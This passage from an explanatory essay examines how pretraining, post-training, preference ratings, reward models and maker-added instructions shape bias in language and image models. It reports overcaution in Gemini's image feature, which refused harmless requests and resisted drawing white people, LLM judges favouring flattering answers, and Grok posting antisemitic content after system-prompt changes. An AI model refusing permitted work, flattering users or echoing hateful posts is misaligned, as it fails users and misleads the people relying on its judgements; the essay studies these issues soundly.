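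It is harder to establish the other half of the argument, that base models are close to neutral. Excluding GLM, the base models scored between -0.73 and -0.15, and -0.73 means odds of about 2 to 1 against China. Bladon and Bent set GLM's base model apart because it behaved so differently from the rest, possibly as a result of having already learned from instruction-style data. Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on A or B, so its score is weak evidence of what it would normally write.

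A base model might also choose a letter without using the story. If it always prefers B, putting the countries in both orders cancels out the preference, and the model looks neutral. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had this problem with a different multiple-choice test in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. The smaller Olmo 2 models strongly preferred particular letters, which may explain why they scored near zero on that test while showing clear bias on others.

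Qwen is the best evidence against this explanation, because its base model put 99.8% of its probability on the two letters and the same test detected a strong preference in its chat model. But this evidence isn't conclusive, and Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may sometimes make an existing bias visible to the test rather than create a new one.

The test can exaggerate a preference too. When the chat models explained their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen chose China about as often as the other country. It tended to pick whichever country was option B and write reasons to match. The probabilities still leaned towards China, but by about 2.3 to 1 instead of 18 to 1. A user reading Qwen's answers would have trouble noticing this smaller lean.

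Even so, the preference extends to invented countries. Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest, while Mistral rated Bretherland highest. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its preference for China on the "more justifiably" question from about 22:1 to about 4:1.

### Whether to blame the humans or the data

The experiment does not fully support the title *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. Post-training also uses data, and Bladon and Bent did not examine any of it. They can't say which part of post-training caused the shifts or whether any company intended them.

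Olmo 3's chat model, like its reasoning model, learned from preferences that did not come from human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the chat model's data consisted of 125,000 pairs of the same large-against-small kind, another 125,000 that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 from longer, partly synthetic conversations. Where companies do use human raters, the raters' own opinions can also have an effect.

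The two stages are also not fully separate, because one model's post-training can affect the next model's pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Alibaba used earlier Qwen chat models to filter the pretraining data for Qwen 2.5 and to write some of it.

Experiments that change the training data are better evidence of cause than comparisons of finished models, and they show that both stages can affect a model's political leaning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on different sets of example answers. Training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Training the same base model instead on Alpaca, which consists of machine-written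 tasks and answers, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of an answer in favour of immigration by 0.15. The example answers must explain the difference, so opinions on policy can change after pretraining, even if the base model already has some.

The usual preference data had little further effect in these experiments because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that clearly conflicted, preference training could also change the model's stances.

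A model can also start to favour a country before post-training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 13B on news articles scripted by the Chinese state, then gave it standard post-training in English. After only 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were, in almost 80% of cases, more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese texts had a similar but weaker effect.

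Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text before, and the articles came at the end of its pretraining, so they probably influenced it more than they would have in an ordinary corpus. But ordinary corpora also contain such texts. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text, shared long passages with state-coordinated media. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the proportion ranged from about 3% to 24%.

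If Chinese-language text carries this influence, we would expect models to favour China more when people ask in Chinese. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) reports this for all 11 models, though it observed their behaviour without changing their training data. Five of the seven chat models Bladon and Bent tested favoured China more in Chinese than in English, but Qwen favoured it less.

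### Stereotypes appear early and mostly stay

Yahia and colleagues tracked a different kind of bias across more than 780 versions of models saved at various points in training. One of their tests has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, adjusted for length. A score of 50% means no overall preference.

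The smallest Olmo 2 model scored 46% before training and 58% after the first 7% of pretraining. It reached 60% by the end of pretraining and was unchanged after post-training. The early rise came as the model was learning language in general. The model also tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its words often appeared together in the corpus. This suggests that it picks up stereotypes in much the same way as it learns which words belong together.

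The total stayed steady, but some individual scores changed. Between the end of main pretraining and the finished chat model, the score for nationality stereotypes rose from 53% to 58%, while the score for race fell from 59% to 56%. Yahia and colleagues also copied internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, from base models into their chat versions and vice versa. The copied activations worked almost as well as the model's own, so post-training seems to have left the underlying mechanism largely intact.

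An earlier experiment supports a similar conclusion about errors of reasoning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two base models and trained each on the instruction data made for the other. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

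Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining. Their main tests don't quite support that, because the tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made sentences. Post-training could teach a chatbot not to voice a stereotype in its answers without changing those probabilities. That would be a real improvement for many users, although the stereotype might reappear in a task where the training didn't apply.

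### How both studies can be right

A model could acquire its opinions on policy at one stage and its favour towards certain countries at another. The web is full of people arguing for clean energy or public healthcare, so a base model has plenty of opinions to imitate. It has much less to draw on when asked whether Canada or Indonesia was right in an invented airspace incident, so its answer has to come from vague associations with the two countries. Those associations may conflict until post-training favours some of them. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

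The two studies also measure different things. Ceron and colleagues' correlation shows whether a model is more supportive of the policies that its data supports more, but not how strong the model's opinions are. Suppose a corpus scores 0.2, 0.4 and -0.2 on three issues. A base model with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and -0.1 correlates with it perfectly, and so does a chat model with scores of 0.4, 0.8 and -0.4. Post-training has made the opinions four times as strong, but r is 1 for both models. Bladon and Bent's log-odds would show such a change.

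Some of Ceron and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. Olmo 3's base model leaned the same way as its later versions, only less consistently, and the example answers used in post-training took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues. On policy issues, pretraining may set the direction of a model's leaning while post-training strengthens it. Qwen's preference for China differs because its base model leaned very slightly the other way.

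The contents of the post-training data probably matter more than the stage at which it is used. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracks another tendency, a preference for harmless options, through the training of two Olmo models. In the chat model, this preference stayed flat through fine-tuning and rose sharply during preference training. The reasoning model went through the same stages but stayed close to its base model throughout. The chat model's preference data ranked responses by how the assistant behaved, while the reasoning model's ranked them by the quality of their reasoning.

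Ceron and colleagues tested none of the models that Bladon and Bent did, so the choice of models could also explain part of the disagreement. Running the country scenarios on every stage of Olmo 3, and the policy statements on Qwen before and after post-training, could test this. Bladon and Bent call testing models with published intermediate stages, like Olmo, the obvious next step.

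## Preference ratings: how raters' tastes and opinions reach a model

Preference data records which answer a rater preferred, but rarely why. The rater may have liked the answer's accuracy, tone, politics or formatting, and training treats all of these reasons alike. A model can therefore learn raters' tastes and opinions along with the judgements of quality that its developer wanted.

### From a choice to a score

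Suppose a user asks how to console a grieving friend. The model writes two answers, one suggesting a prayer and the other a walk, and a rater picks the prayer. To learn from many such choices, developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score, r, and that the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

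P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. It scores both answers in a pair, and training adjusts its parameters so that the formula gives the rater's choice a higher probability.

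The formula cannot distinguish lasting disagreement among raters from a mild preference they all share. If a religious majority of 70% always prefers the prayer and a secular minority of 30% always prefers the walk, the prayer gets a lead of about 0.85. It would get the same lead if every rater were nearly indifferent and picked the prayer seven times out of ten.

The chat model then practises. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. With no other constraint, the chat model might drift towards strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Training then maximises

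average score − β × KL(new model, reference model)

KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the reference is the model after fine-tuning on example answers. Theoretical work often uses the base model instead. Direct preference optimisation, the method talkie's team used, needs no separate reward model but relies on the same formula and penalty.

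The best trade-off between score and penalty has an exact solution:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(r / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so after multiplying the two terms for each answer, one rescales the results to add up to 100%.

### A preference for familiar text

Raters can agree entirely about quality and still pass on a bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour typical text even when it is no more accurate than the alternative. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what they have met before, and to find a statement truer when it is easy to read. The team used the base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how typical it is, and split the reward into two parts:

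r = true quality + α × ln(reference probability)

Here α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. Putting this reward into the solution above turns the second part into another power of the reference probability, since exp(α × ln(p) / β) equals p^(α/β). The result is

new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

When several answers are equally good, the last term is the same for all of them and cancels out. The new model's probabilities for those answers are then the base model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled. This power is greater than one whenever raters have any preference for typical answers.

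The base model might give three equally good answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Raised to the power 3, these become 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.160. Dividing each by that total gives about 78%, 17% and 5%. With a power of 10, the first answer would get more than 99%.

The third answer has gone from one answer in five to one in twenty, although no rater thought it worse. Suppose the three answers are ways of telling a ghost story, and the third follows a West African oral tradition. If thirty pupils each asked for a story, about six would get that version from the base model, but only one or two would get it after preference training. The tradition was already rare in the corpus, and the raters' taste for the familiar makes it rarer still in the model's answers, even if neither the raters nor the company had anything against it.

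Zhang and colleagues show something similar with a story that has to begin "Without a goodbye". In all three of their examples of ordinary output, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold.

To measure this taste, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer much more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than an answer much less typical than its rival.

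This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but less clear evidence that familiarity is the reason. Raters may be responding to the quality of the writing, since clumsy sentences are also improbable and two equally correct answers can differ in how well they are written. The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula for predicting how much variety a model will lose, because the team measured typicality as an average per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

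In four more datasets, raters preferred the more probable answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. That test didn't control for whether the answers were correct, and in one of the datasets the rater was GPT-4.

### How much variety the ratings remove

The team's test on Tulu 3, an open family of models, suggests that preferences are only part of the cause. The team scored the variety of the models' poems from 0% to 100% after each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4%. The larger drop came from fine-tuning on example answers, which cut the score to 20.8% before any rater's choices were used. Preference training then cut it to 10.8%.

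Researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces variety in a model's output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety but preference training reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can leave a model with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data.

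Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. The researchers reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution gives the most typical distribution, which should resemble the one the base model learned. In the Tulu model after preference training, this raised variety from 10.8% to about 30%.

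People noticed the difference as well. Raters compared pairs of outputs and scored them from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement comes from asking for five at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on questions with many possible answers and found that it did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. The probabilities may matter mainly for longer creative work. The method also takes more computation, and smaller models sometimes write worse when they use it.

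Even when the method works, it recovers the variety in the corpus rather than in the world. Models asked to name a US state keep choosing California and Texas. When asked instead for a distribution over the states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities that closely followed how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public training corpus. A state that people rarely write about would still come up rarely, and so would the West African ghost story.

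### Whose opinions reward models match

Raters have opinions as well as tastes. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) tested seven open reward models on survey questions. Some of the questions came from OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from American opinion surveys, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Yang had each model score every possible answer to a question, converted the scores into percentages, and compared them with each group's real answers on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

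How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the models largely matched the same groups better. The average correlation between their rankings of the groups, from best to worst matched, was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and near zero for US citizenship (0.05).

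The best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. These rankings don't fit the common assumption that AI reflects the views of wealthy graduates, but part of the pattern may be statistical. A reward model that spreads its scores evenly over the options will match a divided group better than a united one, whatever the groups believe. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) warn about this effect in a similar measure in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. People with strong ideologies often answer alike, so this effect alone would make them rank low.

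Yang also tested for stereotypes. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim have both fled the scene of a bombing, and the reward model scores three answers to who planted the bomb. If the story gives no further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Two of the seven models, Beaver and DeBERTa, tended to score stereotyped answers higher, and Beaver never gave its highest score to the answer that the culprit was unknown. All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, such as women or Hispanic people.

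In another test, the model scores possible continuations of a sentence such as "He is an Arab from the Middle East." One continuation is that he is probably a terrorist, another is that he is a pacifist, and a third is an irrelevant sentence about a dog that wants a walk. UltraRM, one of the most accurate models on the bombing-style questions, consistently preferred the stereotype. Beaver and DeBERTa chose each of the three about equally often. Because they didn't reliably reject the irrelevant sentence, they may not have processed the test correctly, so their choices are weak evidence of prejudice.

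Telling reward models whose opinion to represent had little effect when Yang tried it for 180 demographic groups. Yang used three kinds of prompt: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question with the group's answer filled in. Most models matched a group better without the prompt. On the stereotype test, prompting made Beaver and another model, LLM-Blender, more likely to reward stereotypes and DeBERTa less likely. Reward models may respond poorly to these prompts because they are trained to score answers, not to take on a role.

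Most of the data is from the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently. Yang didn't train a chat model with any of the seven, so it is unknown how much of their opinions or stereotypes a finished chatbot would pick up.

### Changing who does the rating

Research on other kinds of annotation has shown that labels depend on who assigns them. In a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to mark anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to mark posts written in African American English as toxic. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that working conditions matter too, because hours of distressing material might change what a rater rewards, but they haven't tested this yet.

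If raters' backgrounds matter, recruiting a wider range of people should change the result. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person talked with several of 21 models about topics they chose, often controversial ones, and rated the answers on a slider. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among raters from Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among raters from Africa than it did overall.

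Kirk and colleagues then simulated a few people choosing a model for everyone. They drew random groups from their American sample, let each group pick the model it liked best, and calculated how well that model would have suited the rest of the sample. When 100 men chose, people who were not men tended to get a model they liked less. When 100 white people chose, the average for the whole population stayed about the same, but people who were not white did worse.

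A representative group chose better, but no model suited everyone. The most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite in a set of four. A company that ships one chatbot to everybody will therefore disappoint many users, however carefully it recruits its raters. PRISM's participants were all English speakers and disproportionately white, Western and educated.

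### Changing what raters can choose from

A wider range of raters also helps only if the options differ. ImageNet, an earlier dataset of millions of photographs that researchers used to develop modern image recognition, showed how much the options matter. Its categories came from WordNet, a database of English words. Paid workers checked whether each photograph matched its category, but nobody asked them whether the category should exist. The categories for people included slurs and insults. The artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford drew wide attention to these categories in 2019. ImageNet's team then judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories for people potentially offensive and began removing them.

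Preference raters likewise choose among answers that a model has already written. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between hand-picked answers whose values ranged from religious and traditional to secular, and from security to self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

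The usual way to collect ratings is to sample four answers and ask a person to pick one. Only 15% of such sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included one stressing security. A devout rater given four secular answers can only pick the least bad one, so the reward model learns nothing about faith. Asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

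To check that the answers were the obstacle, Zhang, Milli and colleagues used PRISM's prompts but replaced the human raters with a GPT-4o judge that always picked the answer closer to a chosen value, such as tradition. Even when every rating favoured the same value, fine-tuning on PRISM's original answers from 21 models barely moved a model towards it. With the more varied answers, the fine-tuned models beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

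The team then used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree.

Better data does not guarantee a better reward model. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on PRISM and Community Alignment and found that they relied heavily on shortcuts. On PRISM, the strongest influence was the style of the model that had written an answer. On Community Alignment, the reward models predicted unseen choices much less accurately for people with at most a secondary education. The organisers had recruited nearly all of these people in a second wave to broaden the sample. Training on these people's ratings helped the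 reward models predict those same ratings, but it helped much less with the ratings of other people like them.

### When a model does the rating

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge instead. Talkie's team, for example, had Claude grade answers written in the voice of 1930. LLM judges have their own quirks. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people chose between pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon or flattery. Three commercial judges preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

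Reward models seem to amplify slight biases in their training data. In the data used to train four of them, when only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. On new pairs that tested for jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time. Across all five features tested, the disagreement averaged 39.4%. Training on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost reduced that average to 32.5%.

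Models used as judges also match some people's views better than others'. Occhipinti and colleagues had 23 open models rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were, and compared the results with 43,402 ratings from people whose backgrounds they knew. When the models weren't told whose view to take, their ratings were generally closest to those of white, college-educated raters. They matched men's and women's ratings about equally well.

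The chat versions matched Black raters less well when told to rate as a Black person would, especially on offensiveness. Black raters found the comments more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the chat versions' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but telling the chat versions to rate as a woman would raised their ratings by 0.039. The chat versions seem to have applied a stereotype that these groups take offence easily. The same instructions made base models match every group better, so the stereotyping probably comes from post-training.

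## Gemini and Grok: instructions added by the maker

Raters influence a model through thousands of small choices. A company can also steer a finished model more directly, by tuning it for one purpose or by adding an instruction to every request. Google steered its chatbot Gemini towards more varied pictures of people. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, steered its chatbot Grok towards answers that follow mainstream opinion less closely. Both companies later apologised for the results.

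### The Gemini pictures

At the start of February 2024, Google gave Gemini the ability to draw people. Within three weeks, X users were sharing its pictures of America's founding fathers, Vikings and the Pope. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, nearly all of them showed Black, Asian or Indigenous people. Users who asked for a German soldier in 1943 could get Black and Asian figures in Nazi-style uniforms, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024). The Atlantic's *The Deeper Problem With Google’s Racially Diverse Nazis* adds that Gemini seemed to resist drawing white people at all when users pressed it.

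Google stopped Gemini from drawing people while it worked on a fix. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the offence and bias were "completely unacceptable", as Michigan Public (2024) reported. A US executive order on federal AI later cited such pictures.

### The skew that Google wanted to avoid

Image models learn from captioned pictures, in which some kinds of people appear far more often than others. The Australian Academy of the Humanities cites a study in which OpenAI's 2022 image model, DALL-E 2, drew white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" and "director". Which groups are overrepresented varies with the model and the prompt. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that when the company tested an early DALL-E 3 with a small group of users, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female.

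A company's own precautions can add to bias. OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from DALL-E 2's training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on the filtered data sometimes drew more men and fewer women. Women appear in a disproportionate share of sexual images, so the filter removed more pictures of them. OpenAI narrowed the filter for DALL-E 3, partly to restore pictures of women.

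The skew can also be much larger than any real difference. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models. In US labour statistics, women make up 48% of scientists and 46% of cleaners, but men made up 82% to 99% of the scientists in the pictures and 80% to 92% of the cleaners. The skew grew from the oldest version to the third, and the newest reversed part of that increase. If a model tends to draw the most typical scientist from its training pictures, a small majority of men in those pictures could become almost all men in its output.

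### Tuning the model and rewriting the prompt

Developers can correct a skew in an image model's output by training the model further, so that the same prompt produces more varied pictures. They can also leave the model unchanged and use software to add words to the prompt before the model receives it. For example, a user's prompt for "a firefighter" might become "an Asian woman who is a firefighter".

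OpenAI adopted the second method for DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the technique applies when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender, and is meant to make the pictures reflect the diversity of the world's population. In an internal test, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The test measured whether users noticed variety, which is easier to achieve than matching the world's population.

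For DALL-E 3, ChatGPT rewrites the whole request. A user posted what appears to be part of ChatGPT's instructions in the OpenAI forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*. As posted, the instructions require ChatGPT to state each person's descent and gender, and to avoid giving everyone in one occupation the same gender or race.

OpenAI scored several versions of the rewriting on how well they followed its guidelines. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Revised instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second rewrite by another model raised it to as high as 77.1. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 because a second rewrite would have made the product slower and more complex.

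Rewriting prompts has side effects. Early versions changed details that users had specified, added people to scenes and gave human features to things that weren't human. Even a correctly placed word can change the appearance of someone it doesn't describe. In one of OpenAI's examples, a woman plays the violin beside a male guitarist. Describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian too, but describing him as African had no such effect.

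Google has said less about its method. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at the company, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that it had "tuned" the feature. He explained that because Google has users all over the world, someone who asks for football players will probably want to see a range of people. The Australian Academy of the Humanities suspects that Gemini also rewrote prompts, but acknowledges that outsiders don't know for certain.

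Raghavan said the tuning did not account for prompts where showing a range of people is plainly wrong, and that over time the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Historians' tests of chatbots also found uneven refusals to draw German soldiers. Raghavan said Google never wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group. If so, the company aimed to be neutral on that point, but a model that draws Black people on request and resists drawing white people does not treat groups neutrally.

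Conservative commentators saw the pictures as proof that Google was rewriting history for ideological reasons, while the Australian Academy of the Humanities blames a brittle technical fix. Raghavan's account weakens the claim that Google meant to falsify the past, but it also confirms that the company had a view about who should appear in pictures and built that view into the product. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who works on AI, called for companies to publish such rules and stand behind them.

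### What "a doctor" leaves open

Suppose a user asks for 20 pictures of a doctor. The table divides them by the region the doctors' families come from, under three standards a company might reasonably choose. The first is the medical workforce of an invented European country where 60% of doctors are women. The second is the world's population, rounded and counted by where people live. The third gives each region an equal share.

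| | One country's doctors | World's population | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Asia | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Africa | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| The Americas | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Women, from any region | 12 | 10 | 10 |

The words "a doctor" give no reason to choose one column over another. The company could use the workforce of the user's country, but a pupil in Oslo might be making a poster about medicine in Kenya. It could also use the world's doctors instead of the world's population, which would give a fourth set of pictures because poor countries have fewer doctors per person.

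What counts as equal shares depends on how many groups someone has listed. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, sorted people in generated pictures into three races: Asian, Black and White. FairFace, a widely used face classifier, has seven categories. Equal shares would make one doctor in three Black under the first list and one in seven under the second. OpenAI concedes that DALL-E 3's defaults may not match the makeup of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

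Leaving the model uncorrected means accepting a fourth standard: the proportions in its captioned training pictures, which nobody chose as a description of doctors, plus any exaggeration the model adds.

"A German soldier in 1943" is different because it specifies an army and a year, though it leaves the soldier's age, rank and expression open. Almost all soldiers in that army were white. The exceptions included a legion of a few thousand Indians, recruited largely from prisoners of war, and units from Soviet Central Asia, but a filmmaker who wanted one of these men would normally name the unit. Without that detail, a random mix of races is a mistake, and an offensive one, because it can put Nazi uniforms on people from groups that the regime persecuted.

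A correction therefore has to account for which features the prompt already determines. Raghavan made the same distinction when he wrote that prompts about particular historical contexts should get an accurate response. The tuning could not reliably distinguish such prompts from a request for someone walking a dog.

### How image models draw the past

Models can get history wrong without any diversity instruction. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) tested two Stable Diffusion models and FLUX.1 Schnell, another open model. Their prompts combined 100 ordinary activities, such as farming and listening to music, with ten periods between the seventeenth century and the twenty-first. Each model generated ten pictures for every combination, making 30,000 in total.

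The models tended to depict each period in the media that survive from it. Stable Diffusion XL drew the seventeenth century as an engraving 93% of the time, and still did so 83% of the time when the team asked for photorealism. FLUX.1 drew it as a painting 88% of the time. Most pictures of the 1910s and 1930s were in black and white. These styles aren't errors, but a museum that wanted to show how colourful a street was in 1930 would have to counteract the tendency towards black and white.

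The pictures also showed headphones in the eighteenth century, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s. To count these anachronisms, the team had a language model list likely ones for each prompt. Three vision models, including GPT-4o, then voted on whether each item appeared in the picture. For Stable Diffusion 3, the method flagged 20% of the nineteenth-century pictures and 25% of those set in the 1930s. It agreed with human judges 75% of the time, so these percentages are rough.

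The results on race and gender are even weaker. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić had no historical statistics for most activities, so they asked GPT-4o to estimate who would have done them. FLUX.1 drew more men than GPT-4o estimated, even for cooking, and the models generally drew more white people than it estimated, though less so for the twenty-first century. For the few activities with real data, GPT-4o's estimates were off by about five points on average. But the prompts don't name a country. "A person farming in the 17th century" could be in China or Peru, so, as with "a doctor", the prompt doesn't specify the person's race.

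Companies keep the captions used to train their commercial models secret and may rewrite users' prompts, so audits can only examine the pictures. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with "a person" and three similar phrases that left race open, 400 times each. More than 96% of the people in each model's pictures were white, although Google had apologised two years earlier for showing too much racial variety. Google's model produced more women than men, while OpenAI's produced more men. Balestrio used the developer services, however, and the consumer apps may add their own instructions.

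Users can ask for variety themselves, with mixed success. Raza and colleagues added these requests to prompts for five occupations and tested them on five models. Some models showed a wider range of people, some hardly changed, and others overcorrected so far that their pictures lacked variety in a different way.

A better mix of people also doesn't guarantee that a model portrays them equally well. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared 51,300 faces from 27 image generators with photographs of real people. The highest-scoring group varied across three automated measures of attractiveness, but the faces from prompts for Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian people scored lowest on all three.

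These measures can themselves be biased, so the team also applied them to real photographs. On one measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures. The measure's own bias can't easily explain that increase. A rule that only counts how many people of each race appear would not detect this difference.

### Grok's system prompts

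Grok replies to posts on X, which Musk also owns. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects. xAI said someone had changed the reply bot's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said this violated its "internal policies and core values". The person had got around xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

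xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok was briefly under instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident, it promised stricter reviews, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and public access to its system prompts. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible.

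*xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* describes published prompts that instructed Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. That is sensible advice for reading a press release, but it could make a model express doubt about the Holocaust despite the overwhelming documentary evidence. Whether it did so here is unknown, but the instruction has a weakness similar to Gemini's, in that it suits some requests and does not exclude the others.

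In early July, xAI added instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

A few days later xAI apologised and gave a fuller explanation. An update had restored old instructions for 16 hours. The instructions were to reflect the tone of the post being answered and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI said these instructions, not the underlying language model, had caused Grok to echo extremist posts.

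This explanation is plausible, since a chatbot told to match the tone of hateful posts may well produce more of them. But instructions can only make a model write what it is already able to write, and a model with different training might have refused. By then xAI was publishing its prompts, so outsiders could see it add and later remove the line about politically incorrect claims, but they couldn't inspect the code that xAI eventually blamed.

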